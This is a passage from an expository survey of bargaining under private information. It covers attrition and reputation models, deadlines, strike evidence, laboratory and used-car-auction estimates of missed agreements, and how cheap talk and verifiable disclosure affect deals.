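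In this equilibrium the parties eventually make every worthwhile deal. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem because a deal that has lost half its value by the time the parties make it counts the same as a 50 percent chance of an immediate deal. If both parties discount at the same rate, no sequence of offers can produce more than the second best.

Repeated offers can come close to that bound. In the uniform example with two private limits, Ausubel and Deneckere found equilibria in which one party makes all the offers and the expected surplus approaches 84 percent of the first best. Many other equilibria exist, and some are very inefficient. In one group, sellers reveal their limits through their offers, and buyers then respond as in the Coase conjecture. A seller with a very low limit earns almost nothing after revealing it, so she wants to imitate a seller with a higher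 limit. Only very long delays for the higher-limit sellers can prevent this, and as offers become more frequent, the chance of a deal falls to zero.

### Wars of attrition and stubborn types

Sometimes the parties have already made their demands and each is waiting for the other to give in. Game theorists call this a war of attrition. Suppose A and B each insist on 6 of 10 units, and each day of waiting lowers the value of a deal by 1 percent. A player who gives in gets 4 units. Waiting another day before giving in loses 0.04 units but brings a chance of getting 2 more. The loss equals the expected gain if the opponent has a 2 percent chance of giving in each day.

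When both players give in at this rate, half of these contests end within about 17 days. Each player expects to get 4 units, the same as they would get by giving in immediately, so delay destroys 2 of the 10 units on average. Players who chose randomly between demands of 4 and 6 in the demand game lost the same amount.

Oddly, as Wolitzky points out, the player who values the prize more gives in faster in this equilibrium and wins less often. Each player's rate of giving in has to keep the opponent indifferent, so it depends on the opponent's stakes. In other equilibria, one player always gives in at once, and nothing in the model determines which one.

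Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, resolved this by adding a small chance that each player is stubborn and will never accept less than a fixed demand. Both players know the total and both limits, but neither knows whether the other's demand is firm, so a flexible player can imitate a stubborn one. A player who admits to being flexible loses the contest, because the opponent then has a strong reason to hold out.

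Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, gives formulas for a simplified version. If A demands a and B demands b from a total of 10, and B discounts at the rate r_B, then A gives in at the rate

r_B × (10 − a)/(a + b − 10).

With two demands of 6 and a discount rate of 1 percent per day, this is again 2 percent. If each player has a 5 percent chance of being stubborn, all flexible players have given in by day 150. Two players fail to agree only if both are stubborn, which happens in 1 pair in 400.

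Now suppose A demands 7. At the new rates, a flexible A would be certain to have given in by day 300, and a flexible B by day 225. But both must reach that point on the same day, because a flexible player who was certain that the other was stubborn would stop waiting. A makes up the difference by giving in at the very start with a probability of 53 percent. The higher demand raises B's expected share to about 4.6 units and leaves A's at 4.

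A player is also in a weaker position if it is more impatient or less likely to be stubborn. Abreu and Gul proved that when players can imitate many stubborn types, all very rare, delay disappears and the players' shares are inversely proportional to their discount rates. A player that loses 1 percent a day by waiting would get two thirds of the total against one that loses 2 percent. Equally patient players split the total equally, as in Rubinstein's model with rapid offers.

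A reputation for toughness brings better terms in these two-player contests, but it can hurt a player who bargains with several others at once. In *Reputational Spillovers* (2026), this can happen because the player's reputation carries over from each negotiation to the rest. In *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), which has no hidden types, two players bargain over a perishable good in every period, and each can either stay flexible or pay to commit to a demand of at least half. Clashes can then come from commitments that both players made openly.

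### Deadlines and other sources of delay

A deadline removes the option of waiting for a better offer, so agreements tend to bunch just before it. Suppose the seller in the uniform example can make three offers instead of two, with δ still at 0.8. Then 26 percent of buyers accept the first offer, 25 percent of those remaining accept the second, and 50 percent of those still remaining accept the last. The seller earns 0.206 on average, compared with 0.155 when there is no last offer, because a firm deadline provides some of the commitment power that sellers lack under the Coase conjecture.

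Deadlines can cause delay even when both limits are known. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) considers a party that cannot adjust its behaviour to the number of rounds left, such as a committee with a fixed mandate. Suppose the bicycle's seller can ask only 65 or 55, and the seller's limit is 50 and the buyer's is 70. A buyer who knew it was the final round would accept 65, so the seller could insist on 65 from the start. A buyer who can't tell which round it is may refuse 65 in the hope of getting 55.

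If both the buyer and the seller are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the seller asks 65 until the final round and then sometimes drops to 55. In every round, the buyer accepts 65 with probability 1/3. Asking 65 in the final round therefore earns the seller a third of 15 on average, which equals the certain gain of 5 from asking 55. Talks that reach the final round are more likely to produce a deal then than in any earlier round, but some still fail. Failure is more likely when the buyer is more patient. Wittbrodt finds that the delay is less robust when the parties can adjust the division more finely, since impatient players may then agree immediately.

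The theories of screening and signalling also depend on what waiting costs. With a discount factor, a buyer who stands to gain 50 loses more from a week's delay than one who stands to gain 20. If every round costs a fixed amount, both lose the same, so the seller can't infer their limits from their willingness to wait. *Seller-buyer Bargaining Explained by Fixed Bargaining Costs, Risk Preferences and Value Discovery* (Hwang, 2025) shows that gradual price cuts can still work for the seller in this setting, but only if the buyer dislikes risk.

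### What strikes show

Strikes are a natural test of whether delay reveals limits, because they are costly and their length is recorded. Researchers usually assume that the firm knows how much it can afford to pay and the union does not. In a documentary on the 1984 talks between General Motors Canada and its union, one union leader says that the company might be believed after a month's strike, but not after five days.

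Kennan and Wilson (1989), in *Strategic Bargaining Models and Interpretation of Strike Data*, compared three kinds of model with findings on strikes in Canada and the United States. In screening models the union gradually lowers its demand, and in signalling models the firm waits before making a credible offer. In attrition models each side tries to outlast the other. The table compares the models' predictions with the findings, as Ausubel and colleagues summarise them.

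| Model | Who settles early | Terms of settlement | Difficulty with the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | Firms that can pay most | Wages fall as the strike goes on | If the union can revise its demand daily, strikes should be shorter than the US average of about 40 days |
| Signalling | Firms that can pay most | Wages fall as the strike goes on | More than half of negotiations should involve a dispute, but only 10 to 20 percent lead to a strike |
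| Attrition | Pairs in which one side soon gives up | One side gets everything it demanded | Most wage settlements are compromises |

One American study found that wages fell by 3 percent for every 100 days of strike, while another found no significant relationship. Strikes are more frequent but shorter during economic booms. Screening could explain this if unions revised their demands more often then, but they have no obvious reason to.

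Economists have amended the models to fit the evidence better. Screening can produce long strikes if a strike becomes much more expensive once the firm's inventories run out. Adding a fixed cost of starting a strike can lower the signalling model's high rate of disputes to any level. Unions can also hold out, staying at work under the expired contract while pressuring the firm, so a count of strikes misses many disputes.

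The prediction with the clearest support is that more uncertainty about the firm leads to more and longer strikes. Tracy (1986), in *An Empirical Test of an Asymmetric Information Model of Strikes*, tested it on major American contract negotiations from 1973 to 1977, using the volatility of a firm's share price to measure uncertainty about its prospects. Strikes were more common and lasted longer where volatility was higher. This supports private information as a cause of strikes, but screening and signalling models both predict this pattern, so the result does not distinguish between them.

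Canadian bans on using replacement workers during strikes provide a different kind of test. Quebec introduced a ban in 1977, and British Columbia and Ontario followed in 1993. A ban should lead to more strikes, partly because a firm without replacements may have to accept wages it could otherwise have avoided, which makes the union less certain of what the firm would pay. A study of contracts from 1967 to 1993 linked the bans to higher wages and to longer and more frequent strikes, although an earlier study with a smaller sample found no significant effect. In all of this work, the researchers cannot see the firm's limit any more than the union can, so they cannot check whether the firms that held out longest were the ones that could pay least.

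## How often people miss agreements: laboratory and market evidence

To count missed agreements, a researcher must know both parties' limits. Experimenters can assign those limits in a laboratory, but researchers who use market data need a market whose rules make people's choices reveal something about their limits.

### The same bargain with and without private information

The Coase theorem, which is separate from the Coase conjecture about durable goods, concerns people whose actions affect one another. Suppose a workshop's noise disturbs the house next door. The theorem predicts that if the two neighbours can bargain freely, they will choose the working hours that give them the largest total gain, whether the law gives the workshop a right to make noise or the household a right to quiet. The law only determines who pays whom.

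Private preferences undermine both predictions. Suppose 4 hours of noise a day would be best for the household and the workshop together, but the law allows 10. The household must pay the workshop to stop earlier. The workshop has a reason to exaggerate what the lost hours would cost, and the household has a reason to understate how much it values quiet. They may settle on 7 hours, or reach no deal and stay at 10. If the law guarantees quiet instead, the same incentives tend to keep the noise below 4 hours. In *Status Quo Bias in Bargaining*, McKelvey and Page (1998) proved that, for one class of preferences, any procedure in which honesty is an equilibrium produces an average outcome too close to the no-deal outcome.

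In *An experimental study of the effect of private information* (McKelvey and Page, 2000), pairs of players bargained without a fixed order of offers but could not send each other messages. Some knew each other's payoffs, while others knew only their own. The players with private information wasted significantly more of the possible gains, and their outcomes were more biased towards the no-deal point. Bargaining also broke down often, which the Coase theorem does not predict.

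Comparing the same bargain with and without private information links the extra waste to private information. The comparison does not show how much of that waste a better procedure could have prevented.

### When only one side knows the total

Private information about the amount to be shared causes much the same trouble as a private limit. Suppose again that a firm knows how much profit there is to share and its union does not. If every bargain ended in a deal, the union would have to accept the same amount whatever the profit, because otherwise the firm could claim that the profit was small and pay less. Disagreement, like delay, deters false claims because a firm loses more from it when the profit is large.

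Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher (1991), in *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information*, studied when one side's private information should lead to disagreement. Suppose a firm and a union are dividing a total that only the firm knows, and it is equally likely to be $2 or $6. If the union wants a deal in both cases, it can get at most $2. If it holds out for the larger total, it could get up to $6 half the time, or $3 on average, so it may be willing to lose some of the $2 bargains. If the totals are $4 and $6, a certain deal can bring the union up to $4, while holding out still brings at most $3 on average. Disagreement can be efficient only in the first example, where no procedure could prevent it without making somebody worse off.

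Participants bargained using free-form messages, and this condition helped greatly to explain when they disagreed. Forsythe and colleagues also found that people differed widely in altruism and in their attitudes to risk. Players who are told the odds therefore still don't know everything relevant about each other, though the main conclusions seemed to hold despite this.

Camerer, Nave and Smith (2019), in *Dynamic Unstructured Bargaining with Private Information*, extended the game to six totals and recorded every offer. Only one player knew the total, which was equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 6. Each player first chose an amount for the uninformed player to receive, without seeing the other's choice. They then had 10 seconds to adjust their amounts on a scale. If the amounts matched, they had a deal, and if time ran out, both got nothing. Every failure was a missed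 agreement because there was always something to share. Participants in California played 120 rounds with randomly chosen partners.

An equal split is the obvious deal, but a player with $6 would like to pretend that the total is $5 and pay $2.50 instead of $3. The pretence is unprofitable only if bargains over $5 fail often enough. If bargains over $6 always succeed and those over $5 succeed with probability γ, honesty requires

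6 − 3 ≥ γ(6 − 2.5), so γ ≤ 6/7.

Repeating this step for smaller totals gives ever lower deal rates. The players can avoid many of these failures by giving up equal splits when the total is large. For example, if the uninformed player gets $2 whenever the total is $4 or more, all of those bargains can succeed. The table gives the predictions for both cases.

| Total | Deal rate with equal splits throughout | Deal rate if the uninformed player never gets more than $2 |
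|---|---|---|
| $1 | 29% | 40% |
| $2 | 43% | 60% |
| $3 | 57% | 80% |
| $4 | 71% | 100% |
| $5 | 86% | 100% |
| $6 | 100% | 100% |
| Average deal rate | 64% | 80% |
| Average loss per round | $0.83 | $0.33 |

In California, 61 percent of bargains ended in a deal. Failures cost each pair an average of $1.13 per round, about a third of the average total of $3.50. As predicted, larger totals produced more deals, and many agreements were equal splits even though only one player knew the total. The overall deal rate was close to the 64 percent that equal splits imply, but the average loss was well above the corresponding $0.83. Deal rates must therefore have risen less steeply with the total than the theory predicts, with more failures than expected when the total was large.

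Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in Taiwan and found deal rates of 62 to 66 percent. When they multiplied the stakes by five, the rate was 65 percent, so the small sums do not seem to explain the failures. Inexperience does not explain most of them either. Deal rates rose somewhat within sessions, but people who had already completed a full session still reached a deal only 66 percent of the time.

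Behaviour early in a round helped predict whether it would end in a deal. Camerer and colleagues gave a statistical model 35 measures of each exchange, such as the current gap between the two positions and the time since either player had moved. They tested the model on each of the eight sessions after training it on the other seven. It did better than chance from the first second. A wide gap predicted failure, while a high current offer from the informed player predicted a deal. The players' opening positions remained informative close to the deadline, even after the model accounted for their current positions.

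Some of this predictive power may reflect the total, since a player with little to share has reason to open low. But in the Californian data, a model that used both the total and the players' behaviour predicted better than one that used only the total, so the offers contained information that the total did not. Researchers would have to vary the opening offers experimentally to learn whether a more generous one would have saved a deal.

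### Inferring limits from used-car auctions

Most empirical studies of bargaining assume that it is efficient, as Larsen notes in *The losses from failed negotiations*. Under this assumption, negotiations fail only when no deal would have benefited both sides. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, tested the assumption with records of about 265,000 attempts to sell cars at six American wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010.

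The buyers are used-car dealers, and the sellers are other dealers or large organisations such as banks and rental companies. Each seller sets a secret reserve price, and the auctioneer raises the price until only one bidder remains. If bidding stops below the reserve, the remaining bidder may bargain with the seller, usually by phone, with the auction price as the opening offer. The seller can accept it, walk away or make a counteroffer, after which the two can keep taking turns.

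In three quarters of attempts to sell a dealer's car, the exchange ended with the seller's first response, and 77 percent of those cases resulted in a sale. The sellers who accepted took about $6,000 on average, though they had set reserves of about $7,100. Many sellers therefore accept much less than their reserve, so researchers cannot simply treat the reserve as the seller's limit.

Larsen estimates the buyers' limits from the auction. A bidder gains nothing by dropping out below their limit or staying in above it, so the auction price is roughly the second-highest limit among the bidders. If two dealers bid, the price exceeds $6,000 only when both of their limits do. If this happens in a quarter of such auctions, half of all buyers must have limits above $6,000, because ½ × ½ = ¼.

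The sellers' first responses provide bounds on their limits. A seller who accepts $6,000 has a limit of at most $6,000, and one who walks away has a limit of at least $6,000. One who makes a counteroffer could be on either side. For any auction price p,

share who accept p ≤ share with limits of p or less ≤ 1 − share who walk away at p.

For instance, when the auction price is $1,000 below what the car's characteristics would predict, between 56 and 80 percent of sellers have limits below the auction price. The range is wide because some sellers make counteroffers and some buyers decline to bargain. Calculating these bounds requires no theory of how the rest of the bargaining works, but it requires assuming that, among comparable cars, sellers' limits are unrelated to the auction price.

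The last step is to work out which pairs trade. Larsen shows that in any equilibrium, for a given reserve and auction price, only buyers with limits above some cut-off get the car. If 60 percent of such bargains end in a deal, the successful buyers must be the 60 percent with the highest limits. Comparing this cut-off with the seller's possible limits shows how many worthwhile deals the parties missed.

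Larsen and Zhang (2021), in *Quantifying Bargaining Power Under Incomplete Information*, infer a seller's limit from the reserve price the seller chooses. Each possible reserve gives the seller some chance of a sale and an expected payment. Suppose a slightly higher reserve would lower the chance of a sale by 1 percentage point and the expected payment by $60. A seller who is indifferent between the two reserves must value an unsold car at $60/0.01, or $6,000.

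Larsen's results for the two kinds of seller are as follows. The ranges reflect the uncertainty about sellers' limits.

| | Cars sold by dealers | Cars sold by large organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Bargains that failed despite room for agreement | 17–23% | 20–24% |
| Share of failed bargains that had room | 49–64% | 58–69% |
| Average loss per bargain | $422–1,139 | $223–834 |
| Loss as a share of the first best | 17–23% | 12–20% |

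About half or more of the failures were therefore missed agreements, and the rest were correct refusals. The losses include an allowance for the cost of bargaining.

The estimates measure what a buyer and seller lost by not trading with each other that day. Because the buyer can bid on another car and the seller can offer the same car again, Larsen includes the value of these later opportunities in each party's limit. If every auction house adopted a better procedure, that value would also change, in ways the estimates do not account for.

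### A larger loss than the theorem requires

Private limits make only a small part of this loss unavoidable. For dealers' cars, the best procedure possible with private limits (the second best) would fall $9 to $59 per bargain short of the first best, in which every mutually beneficial trade happens. Actual bargaining falls a further $377 to $1,123 short of the second best.

The unavoidable loss is small because buyers' and sellers' limits overlap so little. Between 82 and 87 percent of the pairs that bargained over dealers' cars had room for agreement, compared with half of the pairings in the uniform example. Buyers' limits also vary less than sellers', which makes them easier to guess. If sellers made one take-it-or-leave-it offer, the average gain would be $2,344 to $4,999, almost as much as the second best of $2,397 to $5,029. A single offer from the buyer would work much less well and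 might produce a deal in as few as 27 percent of bargains.

The deals that the car traders missed were worth nearly as much, on average, as all worthwhile deals. The traders missed between 21 and 26 percent of worthwhile deals and lost 17 to 23 percent of the surplus. In the linear equilibrium of the sealed-bid procedure, the parties miss 44 percent of worthwhile deals but lose only 16 percent of the surplus, so the average missed deal is worth much less than the average worthwhile one.

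Larsen suggests several reasons for the shortfall. Bargaining by alternating offers has many equilibria, and the traders may have settled into a poor one. The procedure may also be wasteful in every equilibrium, for instance because a party who has already heard an offer is less willing to report its limit honestly than one who must report without hearing it. The second best may be an unrealistic standard, since it requires a designer who knows how limits are distributed and traders who understand why honesty pays. Many of these problems might disappear if the traders could see each other's limits. Private limits may therefore cause much of the loss, even though the theorem does not make it inevitable.

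Whether a negotiation ends in agreement also seems to depend on who relays the offers. Larsen, Lu and Zhang, in *Intermediaries in Bargaining*, examined tens of thousands of wholesale car negotiations in which a company's employees relayed offers by phone. High-performing mediators were 22 percent more likely to close a deal than low performers. They succeeded by helping the parties agree faster, not by pushing those who disagreed to keep talking. If mediators handle similar cars and traders, a difference this large suggests that many failures could be avoided without changing the rules.

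The auction also makes bargaining easier by selecting a buyer with a high limit and setting a price floor. When Larsen simulated bargaining between a seller and a randomly chosen buyer, the loss rose to between 39 and 45 percent of the first best. People who bargain without an auction to select the buyer may therefore do considerably worse than the car dealers.

Few comparable estimates exist. Larsen cites Attila Ambrus and colleagues, who estimated a loss of 14 percent in historical ransom negotiations, using a model where only one side had private information. Daniel Keniston collected several thousand offers between passengers and autorickshaw drivers in India, but used them to compare haggling with fixed prices. Matthew Backus and colleagues have analysed millions of exchanges on eBay. With data like these, Larsen's method could bound the limits of whoever answers the first offer, but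 where no auction comes first, researchers need another way to estimate the other side's limits.

### Fairness, overconfidence and other causes

People also miss agreements when neither side has private information, as a fifth of the pairs did in Anbarci and Feltovich's free-form bargains. In *Bargaining and the Joint-Cost Theory of Strikes*, Sopher (1990) had pairs divide a sum that shrank with each period of disagreement. The players had complete information, yet they often disagreed and continued to do so as they gained experience. Some failures in bargains with private limits presumably have the same causes.

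One way to detect these causes is to give one player private information in a setting where theory still allows every deal. Nieken and Schmitz did this in *Contracting under asymmetric information and externalities* (2023), using a project that player A could carry out and that would benefit player B. A either gains from the project and would carry it out without payment, or loses by it and needs compensation. Only A knows which is true, but both know that the project always creates a gain for the two together.

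Suppose the cases are equally likely and the project costs A 20 in the bad case. If the project is worth 30 to B, B will pay at most 15 to make it certain, because there is already an even chance that A will carry it out without payment. A needs 20 in the bad case, so no voluntary procedure can always secure the project. If the project is worth 50 to B, B will pay up to 25, and any payment between 20 and 25 secures it.

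The experiment's results for the bad case were:

| | Small benefit to B | Large benefit to B |
|---|---|---|
| B makes a single offer | A rarely carried out the project | A carried it out in most bargains, but far from all |
| Free-form bargaining | A carried it out about half the time, close to the most that theory allows | A carried it out more often than with a single offer, but well below 100 percent of the time |

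When the benefit is large, theory allows every project to go ahead, so the theoretical limit cannot explain the failures there. Nieken and Schmitz attribute some of these failures to low offers by B, especially in early rounds. With single offers, some players in A's position also seem to have turned down profitable deals because they disliked the unequal division. In free-form bargaining, A and B were less likely to agree when A brought up fairness.

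A sense of fairness can act as another private limit. Suppose someone would rather take nothing than accept less than 40 percent of a total, and neither the experimenter nor the other player knows this. If that person refuses 30 percent, the experimenter counts a missed agreement because any positive amount would have been a financial gain, even though the person preferred to take nothing.

Concern for fairness also makes failures harder to learn from. In the experiment *Learning from Strike*, proposers who did not know the total revised their claims after seeing how earlier bargains had ended, and disagreements became less common. But when players cared about fairness, seeing only the outcomes, not the bargaining behind them, did not reduce uncertainty enough to guarantee that both sides would be better off. A failed bargain might mean that there was little to share, or that someone found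 the offer insulting.

Overconfidence works differently, because it can remove the room for agreement even when neither side hides anything. Suppose a patient sues a hospital for $100,000, and a trial would cost each side $10,000. The patient expects to win with a probability of 70 percent and so will settle for no less than $60,000. The hospital puts the probability at 40 percent and will pay no more than $50,000. At any probability they could agree on, a settlement would save them $20,000. In general, a settlement is possible only if

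(patient's estimate − hospital's estimate) × amount at stake ≤ total trial costs.

Here the left side is $30,000 and the right side is $20,000. The two parties could tell each other their estimates and still go to court, each convinced the other was wrong. Antonio Merlo and Xun Tang used a model of bargaining with optimism to study medical malpractice disputes.

To separate the effects of overconfidence from those of hidden limits, an experimenter could reveal the limits to some pairs and give others neutral evidence about the odds. A credible forecast of the verdict might help a patient who thinks the hospital has misjudged the case, but learning the hospital's limit would not.

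The distinction is harder to draw from market data. A car seller who overestimates what another buyer would pay behaves like one with a higher limit, so Larsen's method would treat the refusal of a good offer as justified. Losses from this kind of overconfidence would come on top of those Larsen reports. A seller who overestimates how much the current buyer will pay may lose the sale by countering too high. Larsen's estimates include these failures but do not separate them from failures caused by deliberate shading.

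## What telling or proving a limit can repair

A buyer who would pay up to 70 and a seller who would accept as little as 50 could in principle avoid missing an agreement by telling each other their limits. But the seller cannot tell whether a buyer who names 70 is being honest, because a buyer with a limit of 90 has good reason to name 70 too. How much a stated limit helps them agree depends largely on how much of the statement the listener can check.

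### Why a bare claim changes little

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains that such a message can still be believable if the speaker would not want the listener to believe anything false. In one example, a job applicant would do badly in a job that doesn't match her ability, so she tells the employer how able she is. If she instead wanted the better-paid job whatever her ability, the employer would learn nothing from her claims. Buyers are usually in that second position. Whatever their limit, they want the seller to think it is low, because the seller will then tend to ask for less.

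*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) shows how a promising plan for sharing information fails. In its example, the buyer's limit is 100 with probability 5 percent, 50 with probability 30 percent and 10 with probability 65 percent. The seller's limit is 40 with probability 40 percent and otherwise 0. The seller hears the buyer's message and then posts a final price. Without a message, the seller always posts 50, so buyers with a limit of 10 never buy, even from a seller with a limit of 0.

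Now suppose the buyer promises to say "A" if the limit is 100 or 10, and "B" if it is 50. After "B", the seller's best price is 50. After "A", the best price is 100 for a seller with a limit of 40 and 10 for a seller with a limit of 0. If buyers kept this promise, the parties would make every worthwhile deal. The seller's average gain would rise from 11.90 to 15.60 and the buyer's from 2.50 to 2.70.

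But a buyer with a limit of 50 gains nothing by saying "B". Saying "A" brings a price of 10 in 60 percent of cases, for an average gain of 24. The seller expects this and ignores the message. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser prove that talk fails whenever there is one good and the seller posts a price afterward. However many messages the buyer and seller exchange, their expected gains are the same as in some equilibrium where neither learns anything from the other.

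Talk can help when buyers differ in what they want as well as in how much they will pay. In another of their examples, a dealer would accept 30 for a car that is either red or blue. Half of the buyers are sticklers, who would pay 40 for their favourite colour and nothing for the other. The rest are enthusiasts, who would pay 48 for their favourite colour and 46 for the other. Without talk, the dealer announces the colour and asks 46, so sticklers never buy. If buyers name their favourite colour before they learn the car's, the dealer asks 40 when the colours match and 46 when they don't. The dealer's average gain rises from 8 to 9 and the buyer's from 0.5 to 2. An enthusiast gains 4 on average by naming either colour, so has no reason to lie.

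Sharing information can also hurt the person who shares it. In an example with two goods, a seller who asks which one the buyer values more can raise the average profit from 335 to 339, entirely at the buyer's expense. Staying silent doesn't protect the buyer, because the seller can treat silence as a preference for the first good.

### Sounding keen

The seller in these examples sets the price alone. If both sides bid after talking, a claim can affect both the price they expect and whether they keep bargaining. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) studied the resulting trade-off in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*. A party that admits to being keen to trade weakens its bargaining position but makes the talks more likely to continue.

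A simple version uses limits spread evenly from 0 to 100. Before submitting sealed bids, the buyer and the seller each say whether they are keen. What they say determines the price that both expect:

| | Seller says "keen" | Seller says "not keen" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "keen" | 50 | 67 |
| Buyer says "not keen" | 33 | no deal |

In equilibrium, buyers with limits above 76 and sellers with limits below 24 say they are keen. A buyer with a limit of 90 gains 19.6 on average by saying so and 13.6 by denying it, because a buyer who denies it loses every deal with a seller who also denies being keen. A buyer with a limit of 70 gains 6.2 on average by claiming to be keen and 8.8 by denying it, so this buyer prefers to deny it and hope the seller says they are keen.

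The claims are believable only because two parties who both deny being keen walk away without a deal, even when their limits, say 70 and 30, would allow one. The deals and prices here are the same as in the sealed-bid equilibrium with two prices, so talk makes a rough claim credible but adds no surplus.

Some online sellers seem to face the same trade-off. Backus, Blake and Tadelis (2019), in *On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling*, compared asking prices across millions of bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 attracted offers 8 to 12 percent lower but were 15 to 25 percent more likely to sell. Backus and colleagues argue that some sellers use a round number to show that they would cut the price for a quick sale. A seller who would rather wait for a better price has little reason to imitate them.

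Talk can also help the parties choose among equilibria. Matthews and Postlewaite (1989) explored this possibility in *Pre-play communication in two-person sealed-bid double auctions*. Bidders who expect different prices can miss every deal, but they can avoid this by first agreeing on a bid, such as 50, after which neither would gain by bidding something else. They have to reveal only whether 50 is acceptable, not their limits.

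Telling each other their limits without proof can help the parties avoid a bad equilibrium, but it cannot improve on the second best, the most efficient outcome possible when limits are private. A mediator could reproduce both the talk and the bids, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem still applies.

### When people talk before they bid

People who talk nevertheless do better than this theory allows. Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002), in *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, tested sealed bids in a setting where no equilibrium captures more of the surplus than the linear one. Pairs who could communicate before bidding captured more than the linear equilibrium would, especially if they met face to face, because they coordinated on a single price that reflected both limits.

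McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman (2003), in *Dyadic Processes of Disclosure and Reciprocity in Bargaining*, report 98 percent efficiency when people could talk or write to each other before bidding. They attribute this to disclosure and reciprocity, in which one person reveals something and the other responds in kind.

The theorem still holds because it assumes that the parties play an equilibrium and care only about their gains in money. Farrell and Rabin took an earlier report of Valley and colleagues' results as a sign that some people tell the truth even when lying would earn them more. The extra surplus is therefore vulnerable to lying. If a seller reveals a limit of 50 and trusts the buyer's answer, a buyer with a limit of 70 could claim 56 and settle at 53 instead of 60. If both parties lie skillfully, they might do no better than strangers who exchange only bids.

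Evidence from a real market suggests that talk helps there too, though by less. On May 23, 2016, eBay's German site began letting people attach a message to a price offer on its desktop version but not in its mobile app. In *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2023) compared bargaining on the two platforms before and after the change. They estimate that access to messages reduced breakdowns by 14 percent among people whose use of messages depended on that access. The effect grew over four weeks, apparently because regular users learned what to write. The estimate covers messages of every kind, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement came from claims about limits.

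### When silence gives a party away

A party may be able to prove its limit. For instance, a buyer might show a letter from a bank stating the most it will lend, or a seller might show a dealer's written offer. Proof removes the problem of false claims but creates a problem for anyone who would rather say nothing.

Suppose a buyer's limit is equally likely to be 65, 75, 85, 95 or 105, and everyone knows that the seller's limit is 50 and that the buyer can prove the true figure for free. The seller asks for a price halfway between 50 and the best estimate of the buyer's limit. If every buyer stayed silent, the estimate would be 85 and the price 67.50. Buyers with limits of 65 and 75 would rather prove them and get prices of 57.50 and 62.50. Once they do, the average limit among silent buyers is 95, and the price for those buyers rises to 72.50. Now the buyer with a limit of 85 prefers to prove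 it, and then so does the buyer with a limit of 95. Only a buyer with a limit of 105 gains nothing by proving it, so the seller can infer that a silent buyer's limit is 105.

Economists call this process unravelling. It stops early if some buyers have no proof to show. If half of all buyers lack proof, those with limits of 95 and 105 who have it can stay silent and be mistaken for buyers without proof. The average limit of silent buyers is then about 89, and the price is just under 70. Unravelling can also stop if proof is expensive or reveals something else the buyer wants to hide.

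Unravelling also depends on the seller sharing the gain after seeing the proof. A seller who can make one final offer will ask a buyer with a proven limit of 75 for the full 75. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines such cases, in which the informed party does not want the other to know everything. The example can then end in several ways:

| | Seller's final offer | Buyer's average gain | Seller's average gain |
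|---|---|---|---|
| No proof is possible | 85 | 6 | 21 |
| Buyers prove their exact limits | the proven limit | 0 | 35 |
| Buyers with limits of 65 and 75 prove only that their limit is at most 75 | 65 with this proof, 85 without | 8 | 27 |

With the partial proof, the parties make every worthwhile deal and both sides gain on average. The seller's best offer to a buyer with a limit of at most 75 is 65, because asking 75 would lose half of these sales. But the full disclosure in the second row is also an equilibrium. If the seller assumes that anyone who won't prove an exact limit has a limit of 105, no buyer can gain by holding back, and buyers would be better off if proof did not exist. *From Design to Disclosure* finds more generally that a party with evidence can do as well as if it had committed in advance to what it would reveal, but may also end up worse off than with no evidence.

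When both sides have something to prove, they can also reveal information in stages. For example, the buyer might first prove that their limit is above 60, and the seller might then prove that theirs is below 60. *Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) finds that the best such exchange leads to an efficient outcome if it ends after a finite number of steps, but in some cases it never ends.

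People change what they say when their claims might be checked. Schroeter and Vyrastekova (2003), in *Does it Take Three to Make Two Happy?*, had pairs of students choose one of eight outcomes within two minutes. Each outcome was worth between 1 and 10 points to each student, who knew only their own points. With every proposal, students could state what it was worth to them or send no message. In some sessions, the two students could also agree to have the computer show them both all the true values.

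| Message sent with a proposal | No check possible | Values revealed if both agree |
|---|---|---|
| Understated the value | 72% | 36% |
| Stated the true value | 16% | 12% |
| No message | 8% | 51% |

Students who might face a check lied less, mostly because they said less. Silence was safer than in the unravelling example because nobody could prove a value alone. Forty percent of pairs agreed to exchange values, and 7 percent of them failed to reach a deal, compared with 10 percent of the other pairs. That small gap may reflect which pairs chose to exchange values rather than what they learned.

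### What shared information changes

Experimenters can go further and tell each side the other's values. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, had students divide chips by exchanging proposals and messages by computer. In some games, each chip was worth 1 cent to one player and 3 cents to the other. When the values were private, the experimenters blocked any message that revealed them. As in Roth's bargaining over lottery prizes, players who knew only their own values usually split the chips equally, while players who knew both values agreed on splits closer to equal earnings. The player with the 1-cent chips then received about 35 more chips than the other player for every 100 divided. Equal earnings would have required a difference of 50.

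The information changed who got what but had no significant effect on whether the players agreed. Only 7 of 184 games ended without a deal, so there were few failures for information to prevent. Both players could always see that any deal giving each of them some chips was better than none. Shared information should matter more when the parties are unsure whether a deal is worthwhile.

In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler (2023) had pairs bargain over three items that might not be worth trading. For each item, the buyer's value and the seller's cost could be any whole number from 0 to 33, so about half of the items were worth trading. Some pairs learned the total surplus available from the three items but not which items would produce it.

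In theory, knowing the total surplus is enough for the parties to find the best trade if they can make offers on bundles. Suppose the buyer values each of three items at 50, the seller's costs are 40, 90 and 40, and both know that the total surplus is 20. The buyer wants 12 of it, so it offers 38 for any one item, 88 for any two and 138 for all three, which leaves it a gain of 12 whatever the seller chooses. The seller would lose on every option except selling the first and third items together, which cost 80 and bring 88. The seller therefore picks exactly the items worth trading, without either side having to reveal its value for any item. This method would not work if the buyer could make offers only on separate items, because the gain from each would be uncertain.

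The experiment supports the argument for items with a surplus of 8 or less, which private information is most likely to put at risk:

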